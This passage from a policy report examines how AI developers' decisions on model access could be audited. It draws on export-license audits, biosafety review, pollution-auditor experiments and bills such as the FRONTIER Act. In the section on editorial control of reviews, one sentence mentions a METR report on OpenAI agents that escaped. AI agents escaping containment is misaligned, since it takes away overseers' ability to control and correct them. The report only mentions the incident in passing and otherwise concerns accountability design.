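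The auditors also looked only at approvals. The bureau had decided roughly 6,200 other applications for China over the same five years, and nobody checked whether it had wrongly denied or returned any of them. To check what a recipient planned to do with an item, the auditors compared the applicant's statement with the item's normal uses, so a plausible lie would have passed.

The same audit found a problem that no sample of licenses could have revealed. Since October 2022, American companies have not needed a license to share some advanced chip technology with Chinese nationals working in the United States. The bureau relied on the companies to prevent leaks but had no program to test whether their controls worked. Sensitive technology could therefore leak even if the bureau's officers decided every license application correctly. An audit of an AI developer's access decisions would likewise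 miss a dangerous capability that the developer had failed to restrict.

The inspector general had counted the departments' joint review among the strengths of the process. A year later, GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) found that officials outside Commerce couldn't easily get all the relevant information. Some said they had recommended denying an application just to trigger the dispute process, in which they would be shown more. In 2023 the bureau sent 614 applications to a committee that settles disagreements between departments. That is one of the bureau's more useful figures, but it is harder to interpret because officials may have raised some of those disagreements only to get more information.

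Defense Department officials also said the bureau had removed agreed conditions from seven licenses without consulting them. The bureau acknowledged removing conditions from five and said those conditions were redundant or irrelevant. These seven licenses don't show how common the practice was, because officials selected them. But GAO learned of the practice by interviewing the other departments, and anyone reading only the bureau's totals would have counted all seven as ordinary approvals.

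Export licensing therefore has better outside checks than any AI access program, because government auditors can read the files and question staff. But these audits would be too slow for AI. The inspector general published his findings two years after the last decision he examined and almost seven years after the first. Within six months in 2026, Anthropic went from giving about 50 organizations its most capable security model to running three access tiers. An audit as slow as the one at Commerce would mostly cover models no longer in use, under rules the developer had since rewritten.

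An AI developer that keeps records of what its users do can make far more checks than export officials can. The bureau completed 1,786 checks on goods after shipment in fiscal 2025, often by sending an officer to the recipient, and its report doesn't give the results. A developer can also immediately cut off a user who misuses the system, while Commerce can't recall a machine that has already reached a foreign army.

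### Reviews of dangerous biology research

Research oversight in the United States has produced much less public evidence. Under a federal policy issued in 2014, institutions with federal life-science funding had to review work with 15 dangerous germs and toxins if it might, for example, make a germ deadlier or easier to spread. A committee of at least five people weighed the risks and benefits and helped write a plan to reduce the risks. Institutions had to explain their review process on request, but didn't have to publish how many projects they reviewed, changed or stopped.

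In 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services added its own review for proposals that might create or use enhanced versions of germs capable of causing a pandemic. It reviewed only a handful of projects in the following years. In February 2019 the journal Science reported that the department had approved two bird flu projects without announcing it. The department also didn't publish the reviewers' names or assessments. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Tom Inglesby objected in the Washington Post that outsiders couldn't judge whether the benefits justified the risk.

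In January 2023, GAO found a weakness in how projects were referred to this system. Funding agencies had to refer a project if they "reasonably anticipated" that it would produce an enhanced germ, but the department hadn't set a standard for what that meant. The same month, the department's inspector general reported on grants to EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that had funded coronavirus research in Wuhan. The National Institutes of Health had decided that the work didn't meet the definition and never referred it. Whether or not that decision was right, a count of the department's reviews would have left the work out, much as a count of refusals leaves out a firm that a developer never invited to apply.

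The rules have also been unstable. A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days.

Biosafety committees review experiments with genetically modified organisms, and since June 2025 the National Institutes of Health has required institutions to post the minutes of these committees' meetings online. Institutions can remove sensitive details first, but the minutes can still show what a committee discussed and which conditions it set. Outsiders can also compare how two universities handled similar experiments.

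University research committees know more about their applicants than AI developers know about theirs. They usually judge colleagues, whose laboratories they can visit and whose experiments follow a written plan. A developer mostly deals with strangers, and an approved user can move from harmless to dangerous work within minutes. But committee members may be reluctant to obstruct a colleague whose grants help support the university, while a developer loses little by refusing a small customer.

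Federal reviews have been few, and the most restricted AI models may also have few applicants. If a developer considered only five organizations and refused one, outsiders would learn more from a short, anonymized explanation of the refusal than from the refusal rate.

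## Proposed standards for access decisions, and the objections to them

Several proposals for controlling access to AI models borrow from older systems. In 2026, four Comcast employees based their proposal on the way researchers report software flaws, a policy consultant based hers on export controls, and three leading developers based theirs on the regulation of stockbrokers. Bills in Congress would require outside audits of AI developers. Most of these proposals concern dangerous models or the government's role in releasing them, and few would do much for a testing firm that a developer has refused access.

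### Who should decide

In May, Aspen Digital, the technology program of the Aspen Institute, published the Comcast employees' paper. The employees argue that individual companies shouldn't decide on advanced access alone, "no matter how well meaning". They want public rules, which they call Responsible Advanced Access, based on coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Under that custom, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and allows time for a fix. The rules would cover who is eligible, what members must do in return, the order in which groups get access, who coordinates the process, and what happens to members who misuse the model.

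The paper recommends that applicants be able to see the eligibility criteria and the application process. Anthropic's December rules largely meet that standard, and OpenAI's meet it less well. But the paper doesn't recommend that developers give reasons for their decisions, allow appeals, publish figures or accept an outside check. A developer could therefore follow all of the paper's advice and still turn away most of the firms that met its criteria, without outsiders noticing.

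The comparison with software flaws is also imperfect because a rejected applicant has less leverage than a security researcher. If a company ignores a researcher's report, the researcher can eventually publish the flaw, and that threat gives the company a reason to respond. A rejected applicant can only publish the rejection, which would mostly hurt the applicant.

The paper argues by analogy and has no data on access programs. Its authors also have an interest in the outcome, since they propose giving priority to organizations whose disruption would cause national harm, and Comcast runs a large communications network. Still, they describe well how a rejected firm has to guess whether the reason was "risk, relevance, or relationships".

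In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) asks about the White House's unpublished framework for reviewing new models: which models it covers, how long a review can last, who decides who gets access and by what criteria, how a developer can challenge a decision, and what the public will learn. She thinks the list of approved organizations may be the most consequential part of the process.

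However, only developers would get the written reasons and the right to appeal that she proposes. If officials removed a hospital from Anthropic's list of customers, the hospital couldn't appeal. Anthropic could, but it might not want a dispute with the government over one customer. The yearly statistics she proposes would count the models reviewed but not the customers refused.

Most of her standards would work for a developer's own access decisions with little change. A developer could commit to a deadline, a short list of possible outcomes and a written reason for each refusal. Her rule for missed deadlines is harder to adapt. She wants a model's release to go ahead by default when the review period ends, but approving applicants by default would give access to people who would misuse the system whenever staff fell behind. Anthropic's practice of giving qualified firms a lower tier of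 access while they wait is safer.

A broader argument is that Project Glasswing made Anthropic an unaccountable gatekeeper. By choosing who could use Claude Mythos Preview before attackers had similar tools, Anthropic influenced which countries' banks and hospitals could prepare first. Even a modest rule, such as admitting credible defenders first, requires political judgment. An American company may prioritize infrastructure that Americans use, while a smaller country might want its own cybersecurity agency to have priority. On this view, a body with democratic backing should set the criteria, and no developer should decide access alone.

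The complaint is fair, since Anthropic chose its partners without publishing criteria. The evidence that an outside body would choose better is weaker. When the US government took over part of the decision in June, it also published no criteria, and it admitted only American institutions. An outside body would need published rules and outside review as much as a developer does.

In April, Anthropic suggested that "an independent, third-party body" of private and public organizations might eventually be the best home for large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing. It didn't mention choosing members or checking those choices, so the suggestion wasn't an offer to have its access decisions reviewed. In October, Anthropic instead moved Glasswing's members into the top tier of its own program.

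### What the bills and laws cover

The most detailed American proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, the Democrat who objected to the limits on GPT-5.6, introduced it on 23 July with four colleagues. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), it went to two House committees the same day. No later action appears to have been reported. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed by the time the current Congress ends in early January.

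The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its requirements depend on a developer's size over the previous three years:

- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Each year it would hire an outside auditor to check whether it had followed the framework.
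- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". This organization would judge whether the framework was good enough, and report at least every six months.

The developer would publish both sets of reports, with redactions. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

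The bill doesn't mention decisions on individual customers, but an auditor could still review some of them. Suppose a developer's framework lists user vetting as a protection against biological weapons. The auditor would be entitled to any records reasonably necessary for its work, so it could read application files and look for approvals that broke the rules. It would have little reason to look for wrong refusals, because turning away an honest vaccine laboratory doesn't make a catastrophe more likely.

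The bill would allow fines of up to $1 million a day for a developer that broke its own framework, but it has no penalty for refusing too many people. This would give developers a reason to turn away anyone they had doubts about.

Developers would also have to publish a transparency report with each new model, including any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions". Readers could learn the access policy from the report, but not how the developer had applied it. A developer could postpone the report if it had released the model under confidentiality agreements for security reasons. Claude Mythos Preview might have qualified for this delay, and because Anthropic never planned to release it generally, the public might never have seen the report.

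The bill would also let the Commerce secretary restrict a model for "particular persons or categories of persons" if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer, but not its customers, would get written reasons and could ask for a hearing. A provisional order could last 45 days, more than twice as long as the restrictions of June 2026. The secretary would have to publish final orders and any decision to lift an order, but not provisional orders.

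States might be unable to fill these gaps because the bill would stop them from imposing new duties on developers to disclose information about a model's deployment if the disclosure relates to catastrophic risk. A state law that made developers explain why they refused someone access to their biology programs might be blocked, though a general consumer-protection law would not be.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page package that also covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research. The package included similar provisions for audits and public reports, and had the Commerce Department's AI testing center license the auditors. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) described it in June as a discussion draft that the House Democratic Commission on AI had opposed within hours of its release. Nobody appears to have formally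 introduced the whole package since. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, would require outside evaluations too. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. The draft looks weaker on this point than Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which in June called on governments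 and industry to set such standards.

Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part of its draft bill that overrides state laws. No member of Congress appears to have introduced the bill. The bill's evaluations concern catastrophic risk, so they would probably also miss mistaken refusals.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and developers of the most advanced models to publish a report with each new one. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the reports in the federal draft, which cover restrictions on a model's use, largely matched those in recent state laws. SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* identifies compulsory audits as the main feature that set Illinois's later bill, SB 315, apart.

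The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce this requirement by demanding documents, testing models and imposing fines. Developers can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply. The code calls for outside evaluation in most cases, and for published summaries where these are needed to reduce risk. It mentions limiting access to vetted users as a possible safeguard, so the Commission could ask how well a developer's vetting works.

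Neither the Act nor the code appears to give a customer that a developer rejects, such as a hospital, a right to reasons or an appeal. By contrast, European law requires Facebook to give users an explanation when it removes their posts.

| | Status, December 2026 | Outside audit | Public reporting | Decisions on individual customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | In House committees | Yearly audit; licensed reviewers for the largest developers | Framework, model reports, redacted audits | Wrong approvals, if the framework covers vetting |
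| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | By licensed reviewers | Framework, model reports | No specific rule found |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Not introduced; Anthropic revising it | By registered evaluators without a license | Not established | No specific rule found |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Not required | Framework, model reports | Not covered |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force; the code is voluntary | Under the code, in most cases | Summaries, where needed | Vetting can count as a safeguard; no appeal found |

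### The industry's standards body

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed regulating themselves. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with the other two (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Stan reported that it would be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and modeled on FINRA, the private organization that oversees American stockbrokers (*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

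Without government oversight, the new body would lack an important part of the FINRA model. FINRA answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency that approves most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its disciplinary decisions. FINRA also runs an arbitration service where customers can bring claims against their brokers. A similar service would help rejected applicants, but it's unclear whether the new body would deal with access decisions.

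The body could usefully agree on definitions, such as what counts as a refusal. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's proposal for federal rules calls for comparable transparency reports and outside audits, but does not specify what must be in place first. Without shared definitions, nobody could compare two developers' refusal rates.

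Common standards could also make a wrong refusal worse. A firm that OpenAI turns down can currently try Anthropic, which may judge it differently. If developers adopted identical criteria or shared lists of rejected applicants, one mistake could shut the firm out of all of their systems.

### Conditions for a credible review

The best evidence on how to choose and pay a reviewer comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues had some factories assigned an auditor at random, with a fixed fee paid from a central fund and some of the readings rechecked by other inspectors. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment made these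 changes together, it doesn't show how much each one mattered. Pollution readings are also easier to recheck than judgments about an applicant's honesty.

The FRONTIER Act would adopt only part of this arrangement. The auditor's fee couldn't depend on the result, and neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, but the developer would still choose and pay the auditor. Hashim reports that Bullock, commenting on Anthropic's draft, predicted that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. This is only a prediction, but the old system in Gujarat had much the same problem.

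Past reviews are good evidence that scope matters. EY's audit of Meta did not assess whether moderators had decided correctly, and the audit of export licenses for China left out refusals, so readers could easily have taken a favorable result to cover more than it did. A review of access decisions needs to cover refusals and withdrawals as well as approvals. The FRONTIER Act has a helpful rule that licensed reviewers must describe any important limits on what they could examine.

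The case for access to the files is also strong, since federal reviewers found wrongful refusals by Medicare Advantage insurers that totals could not have shown. The bill would give auditors access to records, but it would let developers stop yearly auditors from taking notes or copying material, and nobody can compare 300 application files from memory. Restrictions on licensed reviewers, however, must be "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information.

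There is less evidence about editorial control. METR's report on OpenAI's escaped agents was informative even after OpenAI's cuts, and nobody appears to have compared reviews that companies could edit with similar reviews they couldn't. The argument against letting companies edit reviews is still persuasive, since a company that can remove findings has a reason to remove the worst ones. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed reviewers would send their full report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't edit it before the government saw it. The developer would redact the public copy and give a reason for each cut. Only federal and state officials, not the reviewers, could ask for a second look at a cut.

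Evidence from other fields gives some support to written reasons and appeals. Medicare Advantage shows that appeals can correct mistakes, though most patients never file one. Social media platforms give reasons for hundreds of millions of decisions, which suggests that a developer with a few thousand applicants could do so too. No study appears to have tested whether giving reasons makes access decisions more accurate.

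A useful reason for rejection would identify the requirement the applicant failed and the evidence that could change the result. A firm told "Your client reference is older than 12 months," rather than "you did not meet our criteria," knows what to fix. De Mooy wants a developer's appeal to go to a different government authority from the one that made the decision. At a minimum, a rejected applicant's appeal should likewise go to someone who didn't make the original decision.

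Reviewers' recommendations don't always lead to action, as GAO found with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The FRONTIER Act would give a developer 14 days to tell its licensed reviewer what it planned to fix. The reviewer would then have seven days to judge whether the plan was adequate, and the government would receive that opinion. The developer would have to respond to the report, though it still might not fix the problem. In a review of access decisions, the developer could also report which refusals it had reversed and whether it had looked for other refusals based on the same mistake.

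De Mooy writes that a transparency obligation without consequences "is a suggestion". This fits the record of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which has published its yearly report late despite a legal deadline. She proposes that an agency that fails to report should have to notify Congress or an inspector general, and that its authority should come up for renewal if it fails repeatedly. Fines might work better for companies. But a law that fined developers only for wrong approvals would encourage wrong refusals, so developers should also face some penalty for leaving wrong refusals uncorrected.

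### Objections and replies

Developers could object that published criteria help attackers pass the review. A criminal who knows that Anthropic wants a business registration at least a year old can buy a company registered five years ago. But Anthropic also asks small firms for certified testers and evidence of recent client work, which are harder to fake. GAO's fictitious company got its license for radioactive material because an official accepted its assurances, and keeping the rules secret wouldn't have prevented that.

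A developer can also publish what applicants must prove while keeping secret how it detects lies. De Mooy notes that export controls have worked this way for decades, with the government publishing thresholds such as the bit length of encryption keys while keeping its assessment methods classified. Her example shows that this can work, but not how many more attackers get through when criteria are public. Nobody appears to have measured that for AI programs either.

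The risk that criminals will target named users is easier to avoid. A reviewer can examine confidential files and publish counts, so the public doesn't need names to learn how many refusals were wrong. Some members have already advertised that they were approved, and a developer could let the others choose whether to appear on a public list.

The objection that review slows urgent defense is strong when an outside reviewer must approve each applicant in advance. Export licenses, which require this kind of approval, take about two months on average, far too long for a company under attack. Reviewing a sample of decisions after they are made does not delay any applicant.

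Written reasons take staff time. If a developer refused 585 of 10,000 applicants, as in the earlier invented example, and each explanation took ten minutes, the explanations would take about 100 hours. A large AI company can spare that time. For applicants under attack, a fast temporary approval with close monitoring would help more than dropping the review.

Reviewers may also come to favor the companies that hire them. Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed reviewer would lose its license if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate protections, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. The bill also protects licensed reviewers from most lawsuits over a catastrophe, which could attract more reviewers but removes one reason to be careful. Neither rule would do much about a reviewer who overlooked wrong refusals. Assigning reviewers at random, as in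 Gujarat, would be a more direct safeguard, and having a second team recheck some files would reveal careless work.

A reviewer could leak files by accident or for money, and a leak might harm applicants more than the developer. Secure reading rooms and replacing applicants' names with codes would reduce this risk. The risk grows with the number of reviewers and the number of files each one reads, which is a good reason to review a sample of applications instead of all of them.

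Governments and developers also argue that secrecy protects security in general. De Mooy answers that classification should protect specific technical findings, but not the existence, length or outcome of a review. This seems right for access decisions too. An attacker learns almost nothing useful from a report that a program refused 40 small firms and reversed six of those refusals on appeal. But a reviewer who finds that staff can't detect a certain kind of forged certificate should report it privately first, because that information would be very useful to an attacker.

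### Delays, totals and confidential annexes

Delayed publication works for problems that a developer can fix, such as the forged certificate, but works poorly for wrong refusals, because the applicant goes without access during the delay and the model may be out of date when it ends. Any delay needs a fixed limit. The FRONTIER Act would generally require developers to publish audit results within 30 days of receiving them, but its exception for confidential releases has no end date. A developer that never released a model more widely could therefore postpone that model's report indefinitely.

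Totals protect applicants well and can be quite informative if they come from a review of individual files. Suppose a reviewer took a random sample of 300 refusals and judged 39 wrong. The reviewer could publish an estimated error rate of 13%, with a margin of about four percentage points, without identifying anyone. A developer that combines small groups to protect applicants should say which ones. Otherwise, it could hide a high refusal rate in one country by merging that country's figures with those of a larger one.

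A confidential annex can hold information that even careful totals would reveal, such as names or the details of a security weakness. The FRONTIER Act allows such an annex if the public version describes the kind of material left out and gives a reason. Under a similar arrangement in export law, two congressional committees receive the names involved in certain license decisions.

An annex is useful only if its readers can act on it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could order another assessment if an annex raised concerns. Congressional committees can question officials in private but can't reverse a refusal. A rejected applicant would usually see neither the annex nor the discussion of it, and the bill would exempt government-held reports from freedom-of-information requests. The applicant would therefore still need a written reason for the refusal.
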